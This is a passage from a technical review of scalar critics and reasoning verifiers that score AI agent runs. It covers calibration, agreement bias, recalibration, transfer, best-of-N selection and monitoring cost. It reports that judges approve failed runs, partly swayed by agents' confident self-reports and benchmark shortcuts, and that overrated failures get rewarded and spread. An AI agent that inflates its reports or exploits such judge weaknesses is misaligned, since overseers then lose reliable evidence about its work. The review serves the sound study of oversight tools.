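| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 0.00 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 0.17 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 0.34 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 0.47 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 0.56 | 70.6% |

The ratio of successful to failed runs in the training data barely affected ranking or selection, but the ECE ranged from 0.121 to 0.541. The odds formula explains most of this variation. If a verifier trained at 1:8, where one run in nine succeeds, gives a run a score of 0.20, that score corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. For an agent that succeeds 67% of the time, the same evidence gives odds of about 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. The formula doesn't explain why the ECE was lower at 1:4 than at 1:2, or why, on runs by a weaker agent with a 51.6% success rate, it was lower at 2:1 than at 1:1, which is closer to that agent's success rate.

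### Calibration and training rewards

The two judges with nearly equal best-of-N gains came from early, smaller experiments for SWE-RM. The one that made training collapse had three times the other's ECE and an AUROC 0.095 lower, and its scores for successes and failures overlapped heavily.

Shum and colleagues treat calibration as one of the causes, but the two judges differed in several ways. Both were trained on 20,000 runs. The better judge's runs included two successes for every failure and came from several agents and collections of tasks. The other judge's runs included one success for every four failures and came from a single collection and a different agent than the one being trained. In the ratio experiment, moving from 2:1 to 1:4 lowered AUROC by only 0.013, so the ratio alone probably doesn't explain why the second judge separated successes from failures so poorly.

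There is also a mathematical argument for calibration. Reinforcement learning changes an agent's policy $\pi$ along the average of the reward times $\nabla \log \pi(\tau)$, the direction that makes run $\tau$ more likely. Shum and colleagues argue that if the scores $s(\tau)$ are calibrated, they can replace the true outcomes $Y(\tau)$ without changing this average:

$$\mathbb{E}[s(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}[Y(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)].$$

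Calibration alone does not guarantee the equation. A judge that gives every run the base rate $b$ is perfectly calibrated, but the left-hand side becomes $b\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(\tau)]$. This is always zero because the probabilities of all runs add up to 1, so the agent would learn nothing. For the equation to hold, runs with the same score must not differ in ways that the agent could learn from.

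Some calibration errors are also harmless in training. Shum and colleagues used GSPO, which, like GRPO, compares the rewards of several runs on the same task. Adding 0.2 to every score would raise the ECE of a calibrated judge but leave these comparisons unchanged. Ranking runs on the same task in the wrong order would still harm training. The collapse is therefore good evidence that best-of-N gains don't reliably show a judge's value as a reward, but weaker evidence that poor calibration caused the collapse.

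The finished SWE-RM worked well as a reward. Agents trained on hidden-test results alone reached 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and agents rewarded with the test result plus SWE-RM's score reached 54.8%. Agents rewarded with SWE-RM's score alone improved faster at first but finished below those trained on the combination. On Terminal-Bench, agents trained with scores from a judge that Shum and colleagues call poorly calibrated succeeded on 15.0% of tasks, compared with 31.3% for agents trained with SWE-RM's scores. That judge was trained on only 5,000 runs and also had a lower AUROC than SWE-RM, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration either.

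### Agreement bias in prompted verifiers

A verifier that is prompted rather than trained has no labelled runs from which to learn the success rate, and it tends to judge runs too favourably. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They tested multimodal models, which read images as well as text, as verifiers on about 1,300 runs. The runs came from a web agent with a 47% success rate on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of shopping sites and forums, and a desktop agent with a 22% success rate on OSWorld. The verifiers saw every screenshot and action and answered "success", "partial success" or "failure", with partial success counted as failure.

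In one case, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product, clicked the first result and put it in the basket without comparing prices or paying. The verifier approved the run and wrote a justification. Andrade and colleagues report failure detection as low as 50% across both benchmarks, but several models fell below that. The table includes results for self-grounded verification (SGV), a remedy.

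| Verifier | Recall for failures | With SGV | Recall for successes | With SGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 51% | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

Stronger models were less biased, but even GPT-5 missed more than a fifth of the failures. High recall for successes can hide this bias. On the desktop runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 97% of the successes, but its overall accuracy was 71%, lower than the 78% it would have achieved by always answering "failure".

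Rewording the question didn't remove the bias. Andrade and colleagues tried more than 28 prompt templates, including scores from 1 to 10, lists of statements to mark true or false, shuffled options and an explicit "uncertain" option. The answers clustered at the favourable end every time, and the models rarely chose "uncertain". The models did worse when they could choose only between success and failure. On the web runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 36% of failures with this two-way scale and 47% with the three-way one. Scales with more than three levels brought no clear further benefit.

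Majority voting had almost no effect either, raising recall for failures from 47% to 48% on the web runs and lowering it from 63% to 62% on the desktop runs. Voting corrects mistakes only if most verdicts on a run are right. On failed web runs, a randomly sampled verdict was correct 48% of the time. If each verdict on a failed run has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of nine independent verdicts has a 27% chance of being right.

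Self-grounded verification splits the judgement into two calls. In the first, the model sees only the task and the opening screenshot and describes how people usually carry out such tasks. In the second, it sees this description and the full record and gives its verdict. For the shopping task, the description might mention sorting by price, which makes the missing step easier to notice. The method raised recall for failures by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. On the web runs, separate calls raised recall for failures from 47% to 71%, while asking for the description and the verdict in one prompt raised it only to 49%. Andrade and colleagues think a model that has already seen the run tends to write a description that fits it.

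The stricter verifier also rejects more successful runs, although some of these had passed lenient benchmark checks by taking shortcuts. None of the tests included a scalar critic, so they cannot show whether agreement bias is specific to generative judges. Nebius, and Hu and Chong, also found that their reasoning verifiers accepted too many failed runs before training, which suggests that training on labelled runs helps correct this bias.

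### What "success" means on different tasks

AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled web runs, shows that a judge's "success" verdict can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Lù and colleagues tested 12 language-model judges on it, and none was the best on all five of its benchmarks. A judge's precision is the probability that a run it calls successful did succeed. The GPT-4o judge had the highest overall precision, at 69.8%, but its precision was 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks, and 63.0% on the more complex tasks of WorkArena++.

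Part of such a difference can come from the agents' success rates. If a judge accepts 85% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones, 74% of the runs it accepts are successes when half of all runs succeed, but only 41% are successes when a fifth of all runs succeed. To interpret a verdict of "success", a person needs to know how often agents succeed on that kind of task.

Stated scores are only slightly better, because verifiers use so few values. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested whether judges notice faults in agent runs. One judge, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, stated only four different confidence values, and 89% of its stated scores were 0.90.

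### Recalibration on held-out runs

The usual remedy for wrong probabilities is to collect runs with known outcomes that the judge has not trained on, and fit a curve from its scores to the observed results. Let $z = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$ be the log-odds of a score $s$. Temperature scaling fits one number, $T$, and Platt scaling fits two, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$s_{\text{temp}} = \sigma(z/T), \qquad s_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma(\alpha z + \beta).$$

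With $T = 2$, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.10 becomes 0.25. For every $T$, a score of 0.50 stays the same and no other score crosses it. Temperature scaling therefore cannot correct Judge A from the ten-run example, whose failures all scored between 0.82 and 0.88. Platt scaling can, because $\beta$ moves all scores up or down.

Neither method needs much data. *LProp* (2026) fitted a two-parameter curve for question-answering agents on between 103 and 123 examples. It also required a positive slope, which keeps the order of the scores and hence the AUROC unchanged. This is the main limit of recalibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes it through a standard decomposition of the Brier score:

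$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the squared gap between scores and success rates, and recalibration can bring it close to zero. Resolution measures how much the success rate differs between runs with different scores, and uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate. Recalibrating with a curve that only relabels the scores cannot increase resolution.

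*Agentic Confidence Calibration* tests temperature scaling on agents that answer questions, using the average token probability in the agent's last step as the score. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scaling lowered the ECE from 0.424 to 0.139. The AUROC went from 0.614 to 0.610, probably from fitting separate curves to different parts of the data. The Brier score fell from 0.413 to 0.258, which is still worse than always forecasting the base rate, since that never scores above 0.25. On Humanity's Last Exam, where correct answers are rare, the ECE was still 0.436 after scaling, as one would expect if the method had lowered overconfident scores to just above 0.5 and could lower them no further.

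Andrade and colleagues tried Platt scaling on the web runs, using 605 labelled runs to fit the curve. When the verifier stated a score from 1 to 10, 74% of the runs landed in the top tenth of the scale. Platt scaling moved that whole group to between 0.5 and 0.6, but did not help separate the successful runs in it from the failed ones. The AUROC stayed at 0.65 and recall for failures rose only from 37% to 40%, so Andrade and colleagues saw no meaningful gain. The new values were still far more accurate as probabilities, because the recall figures imply that about 56% of the runs the verifier accepted had succeeded.

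Vote shares responded better to calibration. With eight verdicts per run, a majority vote caught 40% of failures and recognised 93% of successes. Fitting a curve to the share of favourable verdicts and choosing the best cut-off on the labelled runs changed these figures to 68% and 77%. A higher cut-off can help because a biased verifier may approve a good run eight times and a bad one six times, and a majority vote accepts both. Self-grounded verification caught 71% of failures and recognised 84% of successes with a single verdict and no labelled runs. Combining it with eight votes and Platt scaling changed these figures to 78% and 79%.

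These tests favour recalibration because the labelled runs and the test runs came from the same benchmark and agent, with similar success rates. Suppose instead that an engineer fits a curve while 60% of runs succeed, and the agent then moves to harder tasks where only 20% do. By the odds formula, the odds of success at a given score shrink by a factor of six. A run with a recalibrated score of 0.80 then has a 0.40 chance of success, but a rule that sends runs scoring below 0.5 to a person would let it through.

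If only the success rate has changed, the engineer can correct $\beta$ with an estimate of the new rate and leave $\alpha$ alone. In this example, $\beta$ falls by $\log 6$, or about 1.8. The correction assumes that the distribution of scores is unchanged within successful runs and within failed runs. Harder tasks may change those distributions too, in which case the engineer needs new labelled runs to recalibrate the scores.

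### The missing comparison

A limited search found no study that reports ECE or Brier scores for both a trained scalar critic and a reasoning verifier on the same agent runs. The closest result is in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, which compares its logistic regression on token probabilities with the agents' stated confidence.

| Questions | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, logistic regression | Brier, stated confidence | Brier, logistic regression |
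|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.196 | 0.140 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.523 | 0.213 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.531 | 0.090 |

The regression was much better calibrated than the agents' stated confidence on all three sets. But it had learned from labelled runs of the same kind, while the agents were untrained and were assessing their own work. The gap is due more to having labels than to whether confidence is expressed as a number or in words.

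In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of several judges on coding and office tasks, including the vote share over ten reasoned verdicts, but none of the judges was a trained critic. In their own method, a language model splits the claim "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug is gone" and "nothing else broke". A model then estimates the probability of each claim from the evidence in the record, and the method multiplies these probabilities. Three claims at 0.9 give 0.73, so small doubts about several claims combine into a lower score. The multiplication treats the claims as independent, and the score will be too low if they tend to hold or fail together. King and colleagues report the lowest ECE and Brier score on all three of their benchmarks without using any labelled runs. One rival method, based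 on token probabilities from a second model, looked well calibrated although it barely separated successes from failures.

In mathematics, Shan and colleagues' generative critic had a lower squared error than their scalar critic, but squared error measures both calibration and the ability to tell good partial solutions from bad ones. The generative critic was also trained to output a probability, so its result doesn't apply to verifiers that are rewarded for correct verdicts.

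## How each kind holds up on unfamiliar agents, tasks and selected runs

A judge learns from recorded runs, but the new runs it judges may involve a different kind of task or a different agent. They can also be unusual because somebody chose them for their high scores. The top-scoring run in a large group is more likely than the others to have a score that is too high.

### New problem sets in mathematics

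The clearest comparison of scalar and generative critics on unfamiliar tasks uses mathematics and science questions, not agent runs. Shan and colleagues trained both kinds to estimate the chance that a partial solution would lead to a correct answer. They trained the critics on problems from DeepScaleR, a mathematics collection, and tested them on other problems from that collection and on three further sets: MATH500, which is easier; AIME 2024, which is harder; and GPQA, which covers general science.

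| Problem set | Squared error, scalar | Squared error, generative | Difference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (familiar) | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 0.0135 | 20.3% |
| MATH500 | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 0.0515 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 0.0275 | 52.5% |
| GPQA | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 0.0283 | 48.5% |

Errors in different rows are not comparable, because success is easier to predict on some sets than on others. If the solver had a 5% chance of success from nearly every partial solution, a critic that always predicted 0.05 would have almost no error. If half the partial solutions had a 10% chance and half had a 90% chance, the best constant prediction would be 0.5, with an error of 0.16. The low errors on AIME 2024 therefore don't show that the critics were better at judging partial solutions to those problems. Within a row, both critics judge the same partial solutions,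 so their errors can be compared.

The generative critic's lead was larger on all three unfamiliar sets than on the familiar one. Shan and colleagues conclude that its reasoning relies on patterns that carry over to new problems. They also say its relative advantage grows with distance from the training data, but this is less clear because the absolute difference was largest on MATH500, which they consider closest to the training problems, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

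Part of the generative critic's lead may also come from its prompt, which included a hint about the solver's average success rate. If the hint was updated for each problem set, the critic could adjust to easier or harder problems. The scalar critic had no such hint and may have kept scoring as if the solver succeeded 29% of the time, as it did on the training problems. Scores that are 0.25 too low on average add 0.0625 to the squared error, which is more than the difference between the two critics on MATH500.

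### From benchmarks to real software work

A critic trained on coding agents' benchmark runs may not work on runs with real users. Wang and colleagues trained a version of the OpenHands critic on 4,238 benchmark runs from SWE-Gym and tested it on production segments. Its AUROC was 0.48 for predicting whether the project accepted the change and 0.45 for predicting whether all the code survived. If the test segments were independent, the standard errors would be about 0.02, so this critic was no better than guessing and possibly slightly worse. Critics trained with production data scored as high as 0.64 and 0.69 on the same two predictions. OpenHands cites this gap as its reason for training the released critic on production data.

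The definition of success also changed in this experiment, from passing hidden tests to surviving review. A critic could recognise working code and still fail to predict whether a user would keep it. Runs with insufficient testing succeeded much less often on SWE-bench, but about as often as other runs in production. The poor transfer may therefore be due as much to the new label as to the unfamiliar runs. The experiment included no reasoning verifier, so it cannot show whether one would have transferred better.

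The production-trained critics did better on SWE-bench, but their training data also included the SWE-Gym runs, so this result isn't a clean test of transfer from production to SWE-bench.

### New agents

Shum and colleagues tested how much a verifier benefits from training on runs by the agent it judges. They trained single-token verifiers on runs by the tested agent, on runs by Claude Sonnet 4, or on a mixture. The tested agents were Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

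| Training runs | Flash: AUROC | Flash: ECE | Flash: best of 32 | Max: AUROC | Max: ECE | Max: best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested agent's own | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0% |
| Claude's | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6% |
| Mixture | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2% |

Training on the tested agent's own runs gave almost the same AUROC as training on Claude's. Training on the mixture raised AUROC by about 0.02 for both agents. For Max, though, the verifier trained on Max's own runs had the lowest ECE and the best selection results. The selection results differ by at most 1.4 percentage points, or seven of the 500 tasks. The source of the training runs affected calibration more than ranking.

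The final SWE-RM was trained on runs by the Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4. On runs by OpenHands-LM-32B, it had an AUROC of 0.748 and an ECE of 0.080, compared with 0.768 and 0.047 on Max. Using SWE-RM to select among 32 runs gave a success rate of 48.8%, compared with 44.6% for DeepSWE's verifier and 41.6% for SWE-Gym's. SWE-RM remained useful on the new agent, though its scores were slightly worse. The agent's different success rate may explain part of the higher ECE. The change of agent was also fairly mild, because OpenHands-LM-32B ran on the OpenHands platform, as did some of SWE-RM's training runs.

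Scalar critics can be more sensitive to a change of agent. Wang and colleagues used their critics to choose from four runs by an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from four runs by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5, and from all eight. The table shows the percentage-point gain over a random choice on tasks where some runs succeeded and others failed.

| Critic's training | Sonnet runs | Opus runs | All eight runs |
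|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym runs only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| With code survival | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| With code survival and 24 features | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the critic trained on code survival without the features had learned cues specific to one model, and that adding the features made the critic more robust. The evidence is thin because the comparison covers at most 148 tasks, so a gain of 2.6 points amounts to fewer than four tasks.

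The gain of 15.9 points on the combined runs is also much larger than the gain on either agent's own runs. A critic could achieve this by scoring the stronger agent's runs higher. Suppose the stronger agent succeeds 72% of the time on these tasks and the weaker one 44%. With two runs drawn at random from the eight, the chance that at least one comes from the stronger agent is 11/14. A critic that always prefers the stronger agent's run, and chooses at random when both runs come from the same agent, would pick a successful run 11/14 × 72% + 3/14 × 44% = 66% of the time. The table compares such critics with the actual results.

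| Selection method | 2 runs | 4 runs | 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefer the stronger agent (hypothetical) | 66% | 72% | 72% |
| Critic trained with survival and features | 66.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
| Always prefer the weaker agent (hypothetical) | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Critic trained on SWE-Gym runs only | 49.2% | 44.2% | 45.6% |

If the critics worked this way, it would explain simply why one did so well and another did worse than random. The close match doesn't prove that they did, because the two success rates are assumptions. If this explanation is right, the 73.8% success rate is weak evidence of how well the critic would choose among several attempts by one agent.

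Nebius compared scalar and reasoning judges on two sets of runs by new agents, which had different underlying models, different tools and a different format for the environment's responses. The scalar judge, a regression critic, still chose better than chance, which surprised the researchers. The reasoning verifiers trained with a penalty for accepting failed runs did better than the critic on both sets, but only slightly on the more capable agent's runs. On those runs, the untrained reasoning verifier did no better than chance. Training on labelled runs therefore seems to have mattered more than written reasoning alone.

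Zainullina and colleagues also reported that the success rate of an agent built on GPT-4o rose from 22% to 34% on 50 tasks with selection among five runs, and to 40% when they added lookahead. They present this as evidence that their search techniques transfer to a stronger model, which is a weaker claim than saying that a single trained critic transfers.

A more capable agent can also make a prompted verifier less reliable. Andrade and colleagues found that agreement bias, the tendency to approve failed runs, was greater in weaker verifiers and in verifiers judging stronger agents. The effect of agent strength is harder to isolate, because the stronger and weaker agents in the main comparison worked on different benchmarks. Using a verifier from a different model family than the agent did not remove the bias. An operator who upgrades the agent but keeps the old verifier may miss more failures,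 even if the tasks stay the same.

### How one wrong score can decide the choice

Suppose an agent attempts an issue four times. One run succeeds and the judge gives it 0.82. The other three fail and get 0.40, 0.31 and 0.22, so best-of-N selection picks the successful run. If a fifth run fails but gets 0.95, selection picks that run instead, even though the judge still ranks the successful run above three of the four failed ones.

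Such errors become more likely as the number of runs grows. Assume that 40% of runs succeed and that 5% of failures, or 3% of all runs, score higher than any success. All other failures score lower than any success. The chosen run succeeds if the group contains at least one success and none of the misleading failures. For $N$ independent runs, the probability is

$$P_N = 0.97^N - 0.57^N.$$

The first term is the chance that the group has no misleading failure. The second removes the cases where every run is an ordinary failure.

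| Number of runs | Chosen run succeeds | At least one run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 62% | 64% |
| 4 | 78% | 87% |
| 8 | 77% | 98% |
| 16 | 61% | 100% |
| 32 | 38% | 100% |

This judge has an AUROC of 0.95, yet using it to choose among 32 runs gives a lower success rate than taking a single run. The rate falls this way when misleading failures are equally likely on every task. If they occur on only a few tasks, the success rate levels off, because selection keeps improving results on the others.

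Shum and colleagues observed a similar decline in SWE-RM. Some versions trained on fewer than 5,000 runs chose worse as the number of candidates increased, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally chose better. Their explanation is that a larger group is more likely to contain a run unlike any in training, and one wrongly high score is enough to change the choice. Selection improved little between 25,000 and 100,000 training runs. Calibration depended heavily on the amount of data. The version trained on 500 runs had an ECE of 0.481, about seven times that of the version trained on 100,000.

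This problem affects both SWE-RM's verifiers, which answer YES or NO, and scalar critics. Nebius reports that its earlier regression critic could make a worse choice when given a larger group of runs, and notes that Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar effect in mathematics.

The consequences can be worse when the scores serve as training rewards. Shum and colleagues point out that a failed run with the highest score in its group receives the largest reward. Training then makes that run's behaviour more common, so later groups contain more runs that the judge overrates.

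### Rising scores during lookahead search

Lookahead search selects actions by score at every turn, which gives a critic's errors more chances to affect a run. Suppose four proposed actions each have a true success probability of 0.30, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest score will average about 0.40, even though the actions are equally good. With eight actions, it will average about 0.44.

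Nebius found that the average score of failed runs rose as the runs progressed, whereas this inflation would have stayed roughly constant if the errors were independent from turn to turn. The scores rose possibly because each action stays in the record. If a confident but unsupported statement raises the score at one turn, it can also raise every later score, and the search may then add another such statement.

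The inflated scores can still help the agent choose between actions, but they are a problem for a deferral rule with a fixed threshold. If an engineer calibrates the critic on ordinary runs and then adds lookahead, some failing runs may score above the threshold and no longer reach a person.

One remedy Nebius describes is to run the search with the current critic, retrain the critic on the resulting runs, and repeat. The training data then includes runs the critic overrated, labeled with their true outcomes. This takes a lot of compute because every round requires new agent runs and more training.

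### Whether written reasoning protects against high scores for bad runs

Nebius argues that reasoning should make a verifier more robust, because having to justify the verdict helps filter out runs that merely resemble good ones. Its reasoning verifiers selected runs better, which gives this view some support, but the largest group had only ten runs, and the verifiers judged only finished runs. The experiment does not show whether their scores would also rise during lookahead search.

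Repeated verdicts can average out accidental high scores, but not a mistake that the verifier makes nearly every time. An agent's own claims can cause such mistakes. In the Sphinx case, the lenient verifier accepted the agent's report despite instructions not to always trust such claims. Written reasoning can also introduce false evidence. The strict verifier's analysis of the same run included source code for a Sphinx function that does not match the real function.

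*R2E-Gym* compares its YES/NO verifier with a version trained on the final patch alone, without the rest of the run's record. Accuracy fell from 71.8% to 68.0%, and the success rate when choosing among 26 runs fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. These drops are part of the evidence that the verifier also relies on the agent's stated thoughts. But the record also contains test output, which is legitimate evidence about the patch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the thoughts.

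*R2E-Gym* also examined the verifier's attention, the weight the network gives to earlier tokens, when it wrongly approved the failed SymPy repair. The two passages that received the most attention were a list of claimed achievements, including backward compatibility, and a passage beginning "Great! The fix works." This is consistent with the agent's confidence misleading the verifier but doesn't prove it, because high attention to a passage doesn't establish that removing it would change the verdict.

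Hiding the agent's comments from a verifier may not be enough to prevent agreement bias. Andrade and colleagues found this bias even though their verifiers saw screenshots and actions without any text written directly by the agent. In one case, the verifier approved an answer that nothing in the record supported.

Reasoning only partly reduced the bias. On the web runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 44% of failures when it answered directly, 47% when it wrote out its reasoning first, and 55% when it used its built-in reasoning mode. On the desktop runs, the corresponding figures were 60%, 63% and 73%. Andrade and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to reasoning that justifies the agent's mistakes.

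A more direct test of superficial cues would change only the agent's commentary and keep the run's actions and observations fixed. For instance, an evaluator could replace a modest final message with a confident one and leave the patch and test output unchanged. Any rise in the score would then be due to the commentary alone. Running this test on a scalar critic and a reasoning verifier trained on the same runs would show whether reasoning reduces the effect.

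Tests that run the code provide evidence that does not depend on how convincing the record looks. *R2E-Gym* trained a second model to write tests and combined the results with the YES/NO verifier's scores. It kept the runs that the verifier scored highest out of 26, then chose among them mainly by their test results. The success rate was 51.0%, compared with 42.8% for the verifier alone and 43.7% for the tests alone. But on most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones, and a few tests passed incorrect patches while rejecting correct ones.

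## What it costs to judge every step

A judge that chooses among finished runs reads each run once. To warn of failure during a run, a judge has to give a new score after every step, which can mean repeating its work dozens of times. The compute required depends mainly on how many tokens the judge reads and writes and on how large it is.

### Reading and writing

Reading a token and writing one take about the same amount of arithmetic, usually estimated at two operations per parameter, or 16 billion operations per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. But a model can read all the tokens of an existing text together, while it has to write tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it. Every written token therefore needs its own pass through the network, and the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory each time.

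Scalar critics and single-token verifiers use nearly all their computation to process the input, while a reasoning verifier also has to generate its analysis one token at a time.

Caching reduces how much text a judge has to reread at each step. As a model reads, each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses to retrieve information from that token when it processes later ones. These vectors depend only on the token and the text before it, so they stay valid as the record grows. A judge that stores them has to process only the newest step, but the earlier text must stay exactly the same. If an engineer puts a step counter at the top of the prompt or deletes an old observation to save space, the judge has to reread everything after the change.

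### A run of 50 steps

Suppose a run has 50 steps, and each adds 1,200 tokens of actions and observations. A separate critic with a cache reads every token once, or 60,000 in all. Without a cache, it rereads the whole prefix at every step:

$$1{,}200 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 50) = 1{,}200 \times 1{,}275 = 1{,}530{,}000.$$

Doubling the number of steps would double the first figure and roughly quadruple the second.

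A reasoning verifier that writes 800 tokens per step writes 40,000 tokens over a 50-step run. If it writes ten analyses per step and averages their verdicts, the total rises to 400,000.

A probe on the agent's own activations doesn't need to process the run again, because the agent has already computed the hidden states. Mammen and colleagues calculate that their action probe needs fewer than 330,000 operations per action, which would take under 0.05 milliseconds on a standard GPU, but they have not measured this in live use. Fast serving software also discards hidden states as it runs, so an operator may have to modify it before a probe can use them.

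### Money and delay

*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for Claude Opus 4.6, a large proprietary model. A million tokens cost $5.50 to read and $27.50 to write. With caching, new tokens cost $6.875 per million to read and store, and stored tokens cost $0.55 per million each time the model reuses them. The table applies these mid-2026 prices to the 50-step run.

| Judge | Reading | Writing | Total per run |
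|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the agent's activations | $0 | $0 | About $0 |
| One-pass score, no cache | $8.42 | $0 | $8.42 |
| One-pass score, with cache | $1.22 | $0 | $1.22 |
| One analysis per step, with cache | $1.22 | $1.10 | $2.32 |
| Ten analyses per step, with cache | $1.22 | $11.00 | $12.22 |

These figures exclude the short instructions to the judge and its one-token YES or NO answer. They hold only if the cache lasts from one step to the next, a scalar critic costs as much per token as Opus, and the ten analyses share one reading of the record. If each analysis needs its own request, rereading the cached record for the other nine adds $7.57.

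Reusing a stored token costs much less than reading a new one, but the judge reuses 1.47 million of them over the run. This costs $0.81, about twice as much as reading the 60,000 new tokens.

A judge's size can affect its cost more than its type does. Gandhi and colleagues list Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, at $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.20 per million written. Even without a cache, running ten analyses per step with this model would cost about $0.16 per run, roughly an eighth of what a cached one-pass score would cost at Opus prices.

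Delay depends mostly on how much the verifier writes. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, timed a 32-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia H100 GPU. It took an average of 273 seconds to write one solution to a competition mathematics problem. Their operation counts imply roughly 10,000 tokens per solution, so the model wrote a little under 40 tokens per second. At 40 tokens per second, an 800-token analysis takes 20 seconds, and 50 such analyses add nearly 17 minutes to the run.

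In the same test, eight solutions took 448 seconds and sixteen took 783, which suggests that writing ten analyses in parallel would roughly double the wait rather than multiply it by ten. The test's 1.5-billion-parameter scalar verifier took 0.05 seconds per solution. At that speed, 50 scores would take 2.5 seconds, although a larger critic would be slower.

The agent doesn't always have to wait for the judge. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each step of a language model's reasoning while the model writes the next one, and reports that this adds at most one step's time. This limit holds only if the judge is as fast as the model it monitors. Even then, an agent's next action may delete a file or send a message before the verdict arrives.

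### Costs in training and in live use

Shan and colleagues estimate that their generative critic for mathematics requires 2.1 times the compute of standard PPO, a reinforcement learning method that normally uses a scalar critic, per training iteration. They calculated this figure from a formula rather than timing a run. Let $P$ be the number of parameters, assumed equal for the solver and the critic, and $T$ the number of tokens in the solutions. In standard PPO, generating and training on the solutions takes $10PT$ of compute, and the scalar critic adds $8PT$, for a total of $18PT$.

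The generative critic writes about 300 tokens for every 120 tokens of a solution. It therefore processes $1 + 300/120 = 3.5$ tokens for each solution token, and the total becomes

$$10PT + 8 \times 3.5\,PT = 38PT,$$

which is 2.1 times $18PT$.

For monitoring, this ratio understates the difference because it also counts generating the solutions and training the solver. The critic's own share rises by a factor of 3.5. Counted the same way, the ratio for the 50-step run is smaller because an agent's steps are much longer than 120 tokens. With a cache, a verifier that writes one analysis per step processes 100,000 tokens, 1.7 times as many as a scalar critic. With ten analyses per step, it processes 7.7 times as many as the critic.

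Scoring less often also lowers the ratio. For a 4,000-token solution, the formula gives a ratio close to the 2.1 figure with 33 scores and 1.3 with ten.

Gandhi and colleagues report costs for complete agent runs. Their critic reads the record every five or ten steps and writes guidance for the agent instead of a score. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified and calculated costs from token counts and list prices. The costs in the table cover both the agent and the critic.

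| Agent | Critic | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 8.8% | $0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | Trained 8B model | 13.8% | $0.04 |
| Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.8% | $0.27 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | None | 20.0% | $0.08 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Trained 8B model | 25.2% | $0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.2% | $0.17 |

Adding the Opus critic made Qwen3-32B about five times as expensive to run. The runs averaged 25 steps, so calling a critic every five steps would mean about five calls per run. Calling it at every step would cost far more.

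The small critic lowered the total cost because the Qwen3-Next agent needed fewer steps with its guidance, according to Gandhi and colleagues. A judge that only gives scores cannot guide the agent to finish sooner, but an operator can still save steps by stopping a run when the scores suggest it will fail.

### Fixed budgets in mathematics

The money spent on a judge could instead pay for more attempts at the task. Two groups compared these uses of a fixed budget, but on single answers to mathematics and science questions, not on agent runs.

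Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared a reasoning verifier with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no judge. The same model wrote the solutions and the verifications. If it writes $S$ solutions and checks each one $V$ times, and a verification is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

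$$C = S(1 + \lambda V).$$

Their fine-tuned verifiers had $\lambda = 2$, so writing four solutions and checking each one 32 times takes 4 × 65 = 260 units of compute, enough for a majority vote among 260 solutions.

Singhi and colleagues found that the verifier, checking each solution 32 times, matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. When they included the compute for those checks, the verifier needed eight times as much compute as majority voting to match it.

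| Model | Problems | Compute to match majority voting | Gain with more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
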